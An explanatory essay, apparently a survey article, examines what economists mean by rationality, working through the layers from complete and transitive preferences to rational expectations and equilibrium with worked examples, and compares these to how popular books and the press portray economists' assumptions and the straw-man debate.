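# Do economists assume that people are fully rational? Popular behavioural economics and the practice of economists

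## What economists mean by a rational agent

A rational agent in an economic model is a decision-maker whose choices are consistent and best by its own preferences, given its beliefs and constraints. These choices include what to buy, how much to save and whether to take a job. Behavioural economics uses findings from psychology to change the usual assumptions about choice. Popular accounts of it tend to start by claiming that mainstream economists assume people are perfectly rational and selfish. Such a person is called *homo economicus*. Antara Haldar, writing in The Atlantic, described this figure as "infinitely rational", with unlimited powers of thought and unlimited access to information, and as self-centred and materialistic.

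Many economists reply that this is a straw man. Law & Liberty's *The Critics' Misplaced Love for Behavioral Economics*, an essay written against Haldar's article, points to whole mainstream subfields that study people who lack information, face uncertainty or have to search and learn. Bellemare (2012) writes in *The Rationality Straw Man (Updated)* that an economist who assumes rationality assumes only that people can compare any two alternatives and that they do not prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A.

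Yet Richard Thaler, a leading behavioural economist, gave a much longer list than Bellemare's in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Behavioral Economics* (Thaler 2016). According to Thaler, the usual agents, whom he calls "Econs", have well-defined preferences and unbiased beliefs, and they choose optimally, which implies infinite brainpower and infinite willpower. They may be kind to friends and family, but they are mainly self-interested. Thaler was talking to economists about their own models, so ignorance of the field cannot explain why his list is so much longer.

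Bellemare updated his post with a reader's better diagnosis, which is that the two sides use "rational" in different senses. The word covers a series of assumptions, and an economist can accept one without accepting the next.

### A ranking without circles

The most basic requirements of rationality concern only preferences. *Completeness* means that a person faced with any two alternatives prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that a person who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman notes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that textbooks disagree about the status of these axioms. One presents them as assumptions about people's actual preferences, another as the definition of rational preferences. Lecture slides from an economics course at MIT suggest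 that "internally consistent" might be a better name than "rational".

Suppose Ann prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a slice of cake, and the cake to the apple. She owns the cake and has $20. She will pay a dollar to swap the cake for the banana, another to swap the banana for the apple, and a third to swap the apple for the cake. She now has the same cake and $17, and a trader can repeat the swaps. Collins, in *Rationality*, uses this arithmetic to explain the "money pump", a classic argument that a sensible person avoids such cycles of preference.

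A *utility function* assigns each alternative a number, with higher numbers for alternatives the person likes better. No such function fits Ann's cyclic preferences, because it would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cake) > u(apple), and no number is greater than itself. If she drops the cycle and ranks apple first, banana second and cake third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. The numbers 900, 5 and −2 work equally well, since only the order matters. (With infinitely many alternatives, a further condition is needed, called continuity. A car buyer who compares cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties violates it.) People "maximise utility" in this sense when they choose an alternative that they rank no lower than any other available to them. As Hausman stresses, utility indicates a position in a person's ranking, not a pleasure that people pursue.

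Even this much is demanding, because the person must be able to rank unfamiliar things and keep the ranking consistent over any number of comparisons. Hausman expects that experimenters could find intransitive preferences in everybody, given a long and complicated enough series of choices, but he compares these to slips in arithmetic, which do not discredit the rules of arithmetic. He also reports that few economists think the axioms are universal truths. Some regard violations as noise around a good approximation, and many use the axioms more as a point of comparison than as a guide to reality. The axioms do not dictate tastes. A man who would rather eat mouse droppings than carrots breaks no rule, unless he also prefers being healthy to being ill.

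Bellemare's "that's all" omits important assumptions. Economists usually also assume, often without saying so, that preferences are stable, that they do not depend on context or wording, that adding a third option does not reverse the ranking of the first two, and that people choose what they rank highest. Without such assumptions, the axioms can end up ruling nothing out. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A defender of the axioms can remove the cycle by describing "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as two different goods. Preventing this requires a rule about which differences count, and no such rule follows from completeness and transitivity.

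### What choices reveal

Nobody can see a preference ranking, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to work from what people choose. A shopper who picks bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B reveals a preference for A. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that she never pick B when she could have afforded A. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

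In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied this test to generosity. Their subjects divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and the experimenters varied what a token was worth to each. On one budget, a subject has 75 tokens, and a point costs half a token for herself and one token for the stranger. Suppose she takes 20 points and gives 65, which costs 10 + 65 = 75 tokens. On another budget, she again has 75 tokens, but the prices are swapped. Suppose she now takes 65 points and gives 20, which costs 65 + 10 = 75 tokens.

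At the first prices, the second division would have cost 32.5 + 20 = 52.5 tokens, which was less than she had, but she turned it down. At the second prices, the first division would also have cost 52.5 tokens, and she turned that down too. She could not have made both choices by following one fixed ranking of the two divisions, whether selfish or generous.

Hardly any real subject behaved like this. Of 176 people, 18 violated one or more of the axioms, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was hard to pass by chance. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms on the eight budgets that most subjects faced. But the conditions were favourable, since the subjects were economics students with calculators, dividing tokens between two people. In an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel, with eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola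 to video games, 95 per cent of subjects violated a version of the same axioms. In *we, the people, who make mistakes*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni finds it puzzling that anyone still believes people are rational even in the narrow sense of being consistent. Sippel's results give that view some support, but it is too sweeping.

From revealed preference, some economists have drawn the radical conclusion that "maximising utility" is just another way to describe consistent choice, so the assumption of rationality makes no claim about anyone's mind. Hausman argues that this cannot be right, using Romeo as a counterexample. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. Choices reveal preferences only to an observer who already knows, or assumes, what the chooser believes.

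### Choosing among gambles

Expected utility theory brings in beliefs in the form of probabilities. It treats an action with an uncertain result as a lottery whose prizes are the possible outcomes. To the ranking axioms it adds *independence*: if two lotteries differ in only one prize, a person should prefer the lottery with the prize she prefers. Given these axioms and some technical conditions, there are utility numbers for the outcomes such that the person always picks the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average. For a chance p of x, and otherwise y, the average is

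U = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y).

The numbers now carry more information than a ranking does. They are measurable in the way temperature is, with an arbitrary zero and unit.

Suppose a person can have $40 for certain or a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If her utility for money is its square root, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3. She takes the $40, and would accept any sure amount above $25 instead of the toss. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to money values the toss at $50, so he chooses it over the $40. Both are rational, since the theory doesn't require a particular attitude to risk. The second person's choice is still rational if he loses the toss. The Law & Liberty essay makes this point about regret, arguing that a good bet can turn out badly and that the quality of a decision depends on what the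 person knew when making it.

The theory's requirements are harder to accept in some cases than in others. By continuity, anyone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture, must prefer some gamble between the $100 and the torture to a sure $10, if the chance of torture is small enough. Hausman asks whether a person who refuses every such gamble is irrational. He reports that many people have also found independence unacceptable, and that some violations of it look reasonable. He adds that expected utility is much less important to day-to-day economic theorising than the plain ranking of the previous layers, a fact that popular accounts seldom mention.

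### Learning from evidence

A rational agent's beliefs must also be consistent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance that it will not. He will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and up to 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker can sell him both for $1.20 and will pay out $1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker can construct such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

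*Bayesian updating* extends the requirement to new information. A used-car buyer believes that 20 per cent of cars like the one in front of her are defective. A mechanic's inspection flags 90 per cent of defective cars and, by mistake, 10 per cent of sound ones. The mechanic flags this car. Out of every 100 such cars, 18 are defective and flagged and 8 are sound and flagged, so her belief that the car is defective should rise to 18/26, or about 69 per cent. In general, the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

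P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Few people do this sum in their heads, even in a case as easy as the car. A full Bayesian has a starting probability for every possibility that matters, and knows how likely each piece of evidence would be under each of them. The rule does not fix the starting probabilities, so a buyer who began by thinking that only 2 per cent of such cars were defective would end up at about 16 per cent after the same inspection, and her updating would be as good as the first buyer's. The "unbiased beliefs" on Thaler's list are a stronger assumption than Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian can be ignorant and mistaken for a long time.

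### Trading the present against the future

For choices spread over time, the usual model is exponential discounting, which Samuelson set out in 1937. The person values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on by

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9 a year, and utility in proportion to money, $110 a year from now is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99 today, so the person prefers $100 at once. Push both payments ten years further away and both values shrink by the same factor, to 34.9 for the smaller payment and 34.5 for the larger. The ranking survives. Nobody who discounts in this way makes a plan and then abandons it merely because the moment has come.

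This steadiness is what Thaler means by infinite willpower, and it does not follow from completeness and transitivity. A person might take $100 today over $110 in a year, yet prefer $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten. Economists call this pattern present bias. Her ranking on any given day is complete and transitive, but it changes as the dates approach.

Impatience is not irrational in this model. A person with a δ of 0.5 is as rational as one with a δ of 0.99, and Bellemare can say that someone who smokes two packs a day may simply discount the future heavily. The formula does have some odd restrictions. It applies one discount rate to everything, and it assumes that a person's enjoyment of Italian food tonight doesn't depend on what they ate yesterday. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson had clear reservations about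 his own model, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for how people should behave, and that economists nonetheless adopted it almost at once.

### Forecasting the economy

Rational expectations is an assumption about how people's beliefs relate to the world, or at least to the economist's model of it. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information.

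He explained the idea with a crop that nobody can store and that farmers must plant before they know its price. Let p be the price, measured as a distance from its normal level, and pᵉ the price that farmers expect. Buyers demand −βp, less as the price goes up. Farmers supply γpᵉ + u, where u is the luck of the weather and averages zero. Setting demand equal to supply gives

p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β.

Suppose γ is half of β and farmers expect last year's price to repeat. After a year with the price 10 above normal, they plant too much and, weather aside, the price drops to 5 below normal. The next year they plant too little, and it rises to 2.5 above. Their forecasts are too high one year and too low the next, and anyone who noticed could profit by selling better forecasts or by planting more when others plant less. Muth's hypothesis removes this pattern. If farmers expect the price that will occur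 on average, then pᵉ = −(γ/β)pᵉ. The only solution is pᵉ = 0, which means they expect the normal price. Unusual weather still makes their forecasts wrong, but no one could have predicted in which direction.

Muth stated that the claim does not mean that people predict perfectly, that they all make the same predictions, or that the "scratch work" of entrepreneurs resembles his equations. Individual mistakes do little harm to the theory unless they are strongly correlated. Thomas Sargent, a pioneer of the approach, describes it in the online encyclopedia Econlib as a modelling technique used throughout economics, in which people often make mistakes but do not persistently err in the same direction.

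Critics of the profession still have some grounds for complaint here. Muth knew the complaint that economists assume too much rationality, but he took what he called the opposite view, that dynamic models "do not assume enough rationality". His own assumption is very demanding. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, DeCanio objects that Muth gave no way for a producer to arrive at such forecasts except by computing them from complete knowledge of the market. DeCanio also argues that competition will weed out poor forecasters only if good forecasts are worth what they cost to make.

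### Other people's choices

In an equilibrium, no agent wants to change its own action, given what the others do. Game theorists usually work with Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

Equilibrium requires people's expectations about one another to be consistent, as well as each person to be rational. Hausman illustrates this with an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or keep quiet, and silence is second best for both of them. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets his best outcome and she gets her worst. If she refuses, she gets her best and he gets his worst. Darcy proposes because he expects her to accept, but she refuses. Both chose rationally, given what Darcy believed. The result is still not an equilibrium, because Darcy would have kept quiet if he had known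 her strategy.

One way to secure the fit is to assume it. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, the standard assumptions are that the players are rational and that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even then, a game may have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they cannot work out which side to choose from rationality alone.

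*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses another of Nash's interpretations of equilibrium, which requires much less reasoning from players. In this interpretation, large populations play the same game repeatedly, individuals learn which strategies work well, and the equilibrium describes where the population settles, so no player needs to understand the whole game.

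### Selfishness, knowledge and calculation

None of these layers requires an agent to be selfish. A person can rank famine relief above a new car, or a neighbour's ruin above both. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, only 40 of the 176 subjects (23 per cent) kept everything for themselves, and the generous ones were mostly just as consistent. Parents who choose shoes for a seven-year-old act on their own preferences, but for the child's benefit. Acting on one's own preferences is easily confused with acting for one's own benefit, and Hausman finds that even the Nobel laureate Amartya Sen confuses the two.

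Gary Becker, who applied economic models to crime, discrimination and the family, said the same in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker 1992). People maximise welfare as they conceive it, he said, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". But he also said that he had tried to pry his colleagues away from narrow assumptions about self-interest, so they evidently held such assumptions. Many applied models add self-interest to the axioms. This is often a sensible simplification, for example in a model of private-equity executives. The popular charge of selfishness is therefore true of many of the models economists build, though not of the theory of choice itself.

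Full information is likewise a restriction on some models, not part of what "rational" means. The simplest textbook theory, in which people rank options without using probabilities, describes people who know everything relevant to their choice. Economists often limit their models to cases where beliefs match the facts, because they can then leave beliefs out. Expected utility and Bayesian updating exist because people do not know everything.

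Calculation is the hardest of the three. Formally, the axioms imply only that a consistent chooser behaves as if she were maximising some function. Ann picks the apple because she prefers it, without calculating anything. Becker counts imperfect memory and limited powers of calculation among the constraints people face, alongside income and time. Thaler objects that economists assume people are as good at working out how much to save for retirement as they are at deciding how many eggs to buy. He compares the two problems to games, since a bright six-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, while grandmasters cannot play chess perfectly. His objection holds even if nobody needs to calculate consciously, because a person who reliably makes the best choice when it is hard to find must have some way of finding it. Defenders answer that a model may assume optimal choice wherever people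 behave as if they had optimised, which makes the dispute one about evidence.

Bellemare's two axioms thus describe the bottom layer fairly well but are a poor description of the standard model, the package of stable preferences, unbiased beliefs and optimal choice that behavioural economists set out to change. Behavioural economists' objections also apply to different layers. When Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics in 2017, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) grouped his work into cognitive limitations, self-control problems and social preferences. Self-control problems conflict with exponential discounting, while social preferences conflict with self-interest but not with any of the axioms. Cognitive limitations can conflict with almost any of the layers below.

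| Layer | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete and transitive preferences | A ranking of all options, without cycles | What the person likes |
| 2. Revealed-preference consistency | Choices at different prices that never contradict one another | Motives and thought processes |
| 3. Expected utility | Outcomes weighted by their probabilities; independence | Attitude to risk |
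| 4. Bayesian updating | Beliefs revised by Bayes' rule | Starting beliefs; how much the person knows |
| 5. Exponential discounting | One constant discount factor, so that plans do not reverse as dates approach | How patient the person is |
| 6. Rational expectations | No systematic forecast errors, given the information and the model | The size of errors; how people form forecasts |
| 7. Equilibrium | Actions that are best given what everyone else does | Which equilibrium, where there are several |
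| Separate addition: self-interest | Concern mainly for one's own gain | How well the person chooses |

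## How popular books and the press describe economists

Popular writers seldom say which of these layers they mean. They also mix several claims: that economists believe people are rational, that economic models assume it, that economists take people to be selfish or all-knowing, and that behavioural economics has overturned all of this. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a modeller may assume something she doesn't believe, and an agent who never makes a mistake may still care about other people.

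In the extracts that Law & Liberty reprints from her 2018 article in The Atlantic, Antara Haldar writes that *homo economicus* has "the persona of the Marlboro Man" and "quickly came to dominate economic theory". She says the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then discovered that real people deviate from his "ironclad rationality", and a new field grew out of their work. But in another passage, which the blog post *False Dilemma* quotes, Haldar writes that economists' models are "meant to approximate reality" and complains that students come to treat them as ideals. She ends by asking for models of actual human beings in place of a "caricature", according to the extract in the Mises Institute's *The Atlantic's "Take" on Mainstream and Behavioural Economics*. Law & Liberty accuses Haldar herself of caricaturing economics.

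### What economists believe

In his bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describes the rational economic model as an assumption that "most economists and many of us hold about human nature", namely that we can make the right decisions for ourselves. The blog post *human irrationality* (2010) transcribes the passage. In a Wall Street Journal article, *How Homo Economicus Went Extinct*, the social psychologist Carol Tavris (2015) mocked economists' "curiously delusional notion" of rational man and asked where such people live. After Kahneman's death, Haldar (2024) wrote in *Remembering Daniel Kahneman* that Kahneman and Tversky had "finally persuaded economists to recognize that people often make mistakes".

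That last claim is historically wrong. In 1759 Adam Smith described people who ruin themselves by buying "trinkets of frivolous utility" and stuff their pockets with gadgets that aren't worth the effort of carrying. LSE's 2017 article *Into the Mainstream* asks the better question of why mainstream economists ignored such biases if even Smith knew about them.

The physicist Sean Carroll took more care when he introduced the behavioural economist Colin Camerer on his podcast in November 2026 (Carroll 2026, *Colin Camerer on the Neuroscience of Economic Thinking*). He told listeners that for a long time the simplest thing was to imagine that people were more or less perfectly rational, then added, "No one ever thought that, right?" Richard McKenzie, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, gives a teacher's reason for agreeing. He writes on Econlib that perfectly rational students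 would already understand their own rationality, so a professor who believed students were like that would have nothing to teach.

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008), the book that made Econs famous, is also more cautious than Ariely's. Thaler and Sunstein attribute the idea that each of us "thinks and chooses unfailingly well" to many people, whether or not they have studied economics, and particularly to opponents of paternalism. A milder version is that almost everyone, almost all the time, makes the choice that is best for them, or at least better than the one somebody else would make for them. Thaler and Sunstein call this obviously false and doubt that "anyone believes it on reflection". They argue that how well people choose depends on the choice. People know which flavour of ice cream they like, but they do worse at choosing between ice cream and fruit, because the effects on their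 health are slow to appear.

Thaler has also described another belief, which economists would find harder to disown. In his first column on anomalies for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he wrote that what distinguishes economics from the other social sciences is the belief that "most (all?) behavior can be explained by assuming" stable preferences, rational choices and markets that eventually clear. Thaler and Imas (2025) repeat the sentence in the preface to *The Winner's Curse*, an updated edition of a 1992 collection of these columns. An economist can have this confidence in the theory and still think that people she knows are hopeless with money, provided she expects their mistakes to cancel out or to disappear in a market.

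### What their models assume

Popular writers are more accurate when they describe the models. Thaler and Sunstein write that anyone who opens an economics textbook will learn that *homo economicus* can "think like Albert Einstein", remember as much as an IBM computer and "exercise the willpower of Mahatma Gandhi". They contrast him with real people, who forget their spouse's birthday and have hangovers on New Year's Day. Thaler repeated the contrast between Econs and Humans in his memoir, *Misbehaving* (2015). *A Bowl of Cashews with Professor Richard H. Thaler*, published in his own business school's Chicago Booth Magazine, likened Econs to Mr Spock. In his 2017 Nobel lecture, which McKenzie quotes in a second Econlib essay, Thaler said that Econs solve problems like a supercomputer, have the willpower of saints and are free of emotion.

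Thaler and Sunstein themselves make the comparisons to Einstein and Gandhi. Gregory Mankiw's popular introductory textbook is more sober: "Economists normally assume that people are rational" (quoted in *Markets Meet Humans*, Fettig's 2008 review of three popular books). Mankiw explains that rational people do the best they can to achieve their objectives, given their opportunities. Under the heading "People are not always rational", he also describes people as forgetful, impulsive and short-sighted.

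But the comparisons fairly describe what the assumptions imply. An agent who always does the best she can, however hard the problem, needs something like Einstein's brain, and an agent who discounts exponentially never gives in to a temptation she had planned to resist. Thaler and Sunstein write that an Econ's forecasts needn't be perfect, which would take omniscience, but mustn't be wrong in a predictable direction. This is close to Muth's rational expectations. The harmless-looking rule that preferences don't depend on context also implies that an Econ in a cafeteria ignores the order of the dishes, which can sway Humans.

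None of the layers of rationality rules out emotion, and a person can feel strongly about the options and still rank them consistently. The comparison to Spock is accurate only where feelings make people choose inconsistently or misjudge the odds.

A problem from *The Winner's Curse* shows how much reasoning a model can require of people. A firm wants to buy another company, whose shares are worth between $0 and $100 to their present owner, with every value equally likely. They are worth 50 per cent more to the buyer than to the owner. The owner knows the value and will accept any offer at least that high, but the buyer has to bid without knowing it.

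Thaler and Imas describe how a typical subject reasons. The shares are worth $50 on average to the owner and therefore $75 to the buyer, so a bid between those two figures should make money. Suppose the buyer offers $60. The owner accepts only if the shares are worth $60 or less to him, which makes them worth $30 on average, and $45 to the buyer. The buyer loses $15 a share. For any bid b up to $100, the average gain when the owner accepts is

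1.5 × b/2 − b = −b/4.

Higher bids lose money as well, so an Econ would not make an offer. Someone who bids $60 still has complete preferences that contain no cycles, so she satisfies the two axioms that Bellemare calls the whole of rationality. Her mistake is in her beliefs, because she hasn't considered what she could infer about the value of the shares from the owner's acceptance. Bayesian updating requires that kind of inference.

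Kahneman's wording is hard to fault in the news story *Experimenting on humans*, where he told a reporter that standard economics makes assumptions, "and one routinely made is that economic agents are rational". When Carroll asked Camerer how accurate the stereotype was, Camerer compared the rational agent to a limiting case in physics. He thought a few people might come close, such as a wine expert who has tasted a great deal and doesn't follow the crowd. He considered completeness the core of the theory and trade-offs its trickiest part, because people must weigh things as different as their safety and the annoyance of an oversensitive smoke alarm. Bellemare described completeness as one of two "seemingly simple" assumptions.

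### Greed and omniscience

Kahneman first read about the agent of economic theory in the early 1970s, in a report by the economist Bruno Frey. In *A Psychological Perspective on Economics*, Kahneman recalls that Frey described this agent as rational and selfish, with tastes that do not change. Kahneman's training as a psychologist had taught him "not to believe a word of it". Thirty years later he looked through some introductory textbooks and found the same assumptions.

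Other writers emphasise the assumption of selfishness. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Psychologist Explains Why Economists—and Liberals—Get Human Nature Wrong* describes a "mono-motivated, self-seeking figure" that has appeared in the textbooks since the 1950s. Michael Shermer, a science writer whose book Fettig reviews, defines *homo economicus* partly by self-interest and calls him "the bedrock of traditional economics".

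The theory of choice doesn't require self-interest, and Thaler and Imas get this right. They call selfishness "an additional component of economic theory as practiced", separate from rationality, and say the selfish agent can still care about close friends and some relatives. Imas has taught with the old columns and says they showed his students that people are not the "selfish money maximizers" suggested in some of their other classes.

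James R. Rogers, who wrote the Law & Liberty reply to Haldar, objects that even a model with purely material goods implies no view of human nature. A model in which people want income works equally well for a hedonist and for a follower of the preacher John Wesley, who told his congregations to make all they could and give all they could. In Law & Liberty's *Assumptions in Economics Are Like Maps*, Rogers argues that an economist who studies the demand for bread leaves out the shoppers' religion because it hardly affects what they buy, much as a road map leaves out most of the landscape. If the bread is for communion, the economist should include religion.

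This is a good defence of leaving out things that make no difference, but it does not justify a model of selfish agents in settings where generosity changes what people do. Rogers accepts this when he says that a model fails if it omits relevant details. Thaler's column on cooperation concerned a setting where generosity matters. When people can contribute to something that everyone will share, the selfish model predicts that they will all free-ride, and Thaler and Imas list that prediction among the failures of the standard theory.

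The claim about unlimited knowledge is much weaker. Haldar gave *homo economicus* unlimited access to information. According to the Behavioral Science & Policy Association's *Freeing Econ 101*, first-year students enter a "fantasyland" of perfectly rational people with perfect information. That may be a fair account of some introductory courses, but it is wrong about economics as a whole. The takeover problem would make no sense if the standard theory assumed that the buyer knew what the shares were worth. A 2021 NPR newsletter, republished by the public broadcaster GPB, gets this right, though it calls the dominant model "a cartoon". In its description, the model's imaginary people may have limited information, but they always make the best choice their constraints allow.

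Rogers's reply also has a gap. The subfields he cites, on search and incomplete information, answer Haldar's charge of unlimited information. But they all keep the standard assumption of rationality, as he says himself, so an agent in these models may know very little and still draw every correct conclusion from what she knows. Haldar's other charge, of unlimited cognitive capacity, therefore still applies to most of these models, though Rogers also mentions computational economists who limit what their agents can work out.

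### Has behavioural economics overturned economics?

The publisher's description of *The Winner's Curse* differs from the preface. Simon & Schuster's web page for the book says that Thaler's columns attacked the central idea of economics, which it sums up as a belief in "selfish, rational optimizers". It also quotes a Publishers Weekly reviewer who enjoyed watching Thaler and Imas "gleefully trash numerous central dogmas". Inside the book, Thaler and Imas say that the anomalies have held up and that many are important, but they caution, "We do not think there has been a paradigm shift". Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book for ProMarket, reports that they see economics textbooks as still neoclassical, with behavioural findings usually confined to a separate chapter, and that they expect no general theory ever to replace the standard one.

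Thaler was also moderate in *Misbehaving*, where he told readers that there was no need to throw away everything economists know about markets. Ariely sounds more radical. In a chapter called "The Fallacy of Supply and Demand", he argues that arbitrary starting prices shape what consumers are willing to pay, so supply and demand are not independent forces. Yet when he turns to the implications, in a passage that Fettig quotes, he asks only whether it would "make sense to modify standard economics". Fettig noticed that Shermer undermines his chapter "The Extinction of Homo Economicus" by quoting Camerer in it as saying that rational choice theory "still gets it right often enough" to be a useful approximation.

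In *The Logic of Life*, another popular book in Fettig's review, Tim Harford defends the rational model, arguing that people are rational "nearly enough and often enough" for the assumption to be very useful. Following Gary Becker, he explains the rise in divorce partly by labour-saving technology in the home. Once housework took less time, couples gained less from having one partner specialise in it, more women had jobs, and fewer of them had to stay in a miserable marriage for the money.

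Reviewers and columnists tend to make stronger claims than the authors they admire. The paperback of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* carries The Economist's comparison of Kahneman with Copernicus and Darwin, though for supposedly overturning people's flattering picture of themselves rather than a theory in economics. Prospect's reviewer read Kahneman as arguing that economists "had been misguided" until he and Tversky came along, and mostly agreed. Judging by the summary in LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman's conclusions are subtler. He objects to defining rationality as complete consistency, because reasonable people fail that test, and he denies that Humans are irrational. MPR News' *Rethinking illusion of 'homo economicus'* (2014), a commentary on Ariely's work, called for rethinking economic theory.

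After Thaler won the Nobel prize in 2017, a student column in The Daily Texan, *Economics courses play vital role in student intellectual growth* (2017), said that "People do not act rationally." It recommended taking more economics courses, which makes sense only if behavioural economics is part of economics rather than a replacement for it. The prize committee's background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), takes a similar view, describing his achievement as "integrating economics with psychology".

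*La economía como cognición humana*, an October 2026 column in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Prensa, claims that the year's Nobel prize for Robert Hall and Michael Woodford exposed as an illusion the orthodox idea that citizens and the economy react like clockwork. The column reports that the Academy honoured them for work on the microeconomic foundations of macroeconomic stabilisation. The columnist reasons that this work put people's expectations about the future at the centre of macroeconomics, and that expectations are a matter of human psychology. But Muth's farmers also act on expectations about the future, and their expectations are rational. A theory in which expectations drive the economy may or may not assume that people forecast without bias. The column also mentions that, minutes after the announcement, Woodford went to give his students an exam on cognitive mechanisms and economic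 behaviour, a subject he teaches but not the reason for the prize.

Don Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, distinguishes between writers who use "revolutionary rhetoric" to promote a paradigm shift and the leading behavioural economists, who generally say that their approach complements the standard theory. The examples above fit that description, but Ross gives no counts, and neither does the economist David K. Levine when he complains that it has become "so very fashionable" to criticise economic theory for its focus on rationality. Measuring how common each portrayal is would require drawing a sample of books and articles by a fixed rule and having coders classify the claims in each one. Hand-picked examples can show that a claim is being made, but not how common it is, and they probably overstate how crude the coverage is, because people like to quote the crudest sentences.

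### The straw-man charge and Thaler's reply

Economists who complain of a straw man don't all make the same complaint. Bellemare argues that critics attack a much stronger assumption than the one economists make. His example is a teenager who stands on the roof of a friend's moving car. This is very stupid, but it isn't irrational if the boy cares enough about impressing his girlfriend. "People do dumb things" is therefore no argument against economists. But Bellemare does refer readers to a 1998 article by the behavioural economist Matthew Rabin for a critique with "real traction".

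Unlike Bellemare, McKenzie admits that economists use a false premise. He calls perfect rationality "demonstrably false on its face" and writes that people "are not, and cannot be, as rational as economists say". But he accuses behavioural economists of unfairly attacking an assumption that its users never meant as a description. He argues that a brain with limited energy would waste it by trying to decide everything perfectly, so losing one's keys now and then can make sense if never losing them would take too much attention. Scott Sumner, who answered Haldar on Econlib, takes a similar view. He would have teachers mention briefly that rational choice is "a useful fiction" and describes real behaviour imperfectly.

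Bellemare thinks economists make a weak assumption about rationality, which ordinary foolishness doesn't refute, while McKenzie thinks they make a strong one that is false but useful. Anyone who uses both arguments to defend the same model is equivocating as much as the critics are. Rogers says instead that mainstream economists abandoned the view Haldar describes "some time ago", which implies that they once held it.

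McKenzie also says that behavioural economists exaggerate the irrationality they find. One of his examples is a choice between $800 for certain and an 85 per cent chance of $1,000, which is worth $850 on average. Between 70 and 85 per cent of his MBA students take the $800. When he lowers the sure sum to $750, fewer take it. When he replaces the single gamble with ten draws for $100 each, or a hundred draws for $10 each, more students gamble, because the risk is smaller. He concludes that his students are "predictably rational".

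McKenzie is right that none of these choices breaks a rule, since expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk. But the example suits his purpose poorly, because Kahneman and Tversky used that choice to illustrate risk aversion, not to prove irrationality. He also reports a result that is more awkward for the standard model. When he calls the options "business ventures", the share of students who gamble falls sharply, though the sums and the odds are the same. He suggests that the students may read different risks into the new words. If they don't, their preferences depend on the wording, which the standard model rules out.

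Thaler and Imas answer the straw-man charge in their preface. For the new edition, they allowed themselves to rewrite and combine the old columns, but not to add any finding that did not exist when a column first appeared. They put later evidence in separate updates. In the main chapters they are therefore arguing with the economists of the 1980s and 1990s, and they admit that readers may sometimes feel they are "arguing with straw men". They ask those readers to believe that "very real economists" disagreed with the premise of every column, and that many published articles to show that an anomaly was an illusion or could easily be explained in standard terms. When Thaler arrived at the University of Chicago in 1995, a new colleague called the field a "passing fad".

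The audience for the columns makes this reply more credible. Thaler was writing in a journal of the American Economic Association, and in an early survey of the association's members, half said they read the column regularly. These readers could have told if he had invented his opponents. Lucky gives an example of the resistance Thaler met. When people cooperated in experiments more than selfish agents would, some economists suggested that the participants had not understood the game. Thaler and Imas mock the implication that people "really are the selfish jerks described in economic models" and behave decently only because an experiment has confused them. Economists who argued this way were treating selfishness as more than a convenient simplification, since they expected the model to describe how people would act once they understood the game.

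The reply is less effective against McKenzie and Sumner, because two sides can dispute whether a particular result has a standard explanation without either believing that people are perfectly rational. David Friedman, an economist who has long defended the assumption of rationality, shows how the two questions differ. In *Beyond Rationality?*, he restates his old argument that "the tendency to be rational" is the consistent, and therefore predictable, part of human behaviour, so economists had no alternative to assuming rationality until someone produced a usable theory of irrational behaviour. He thinks *Thinking, Fast and Slow* challenges that argument because Kahneman explains why people make the particular mistakes they make.

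## How economists have defended and criticised the assumption

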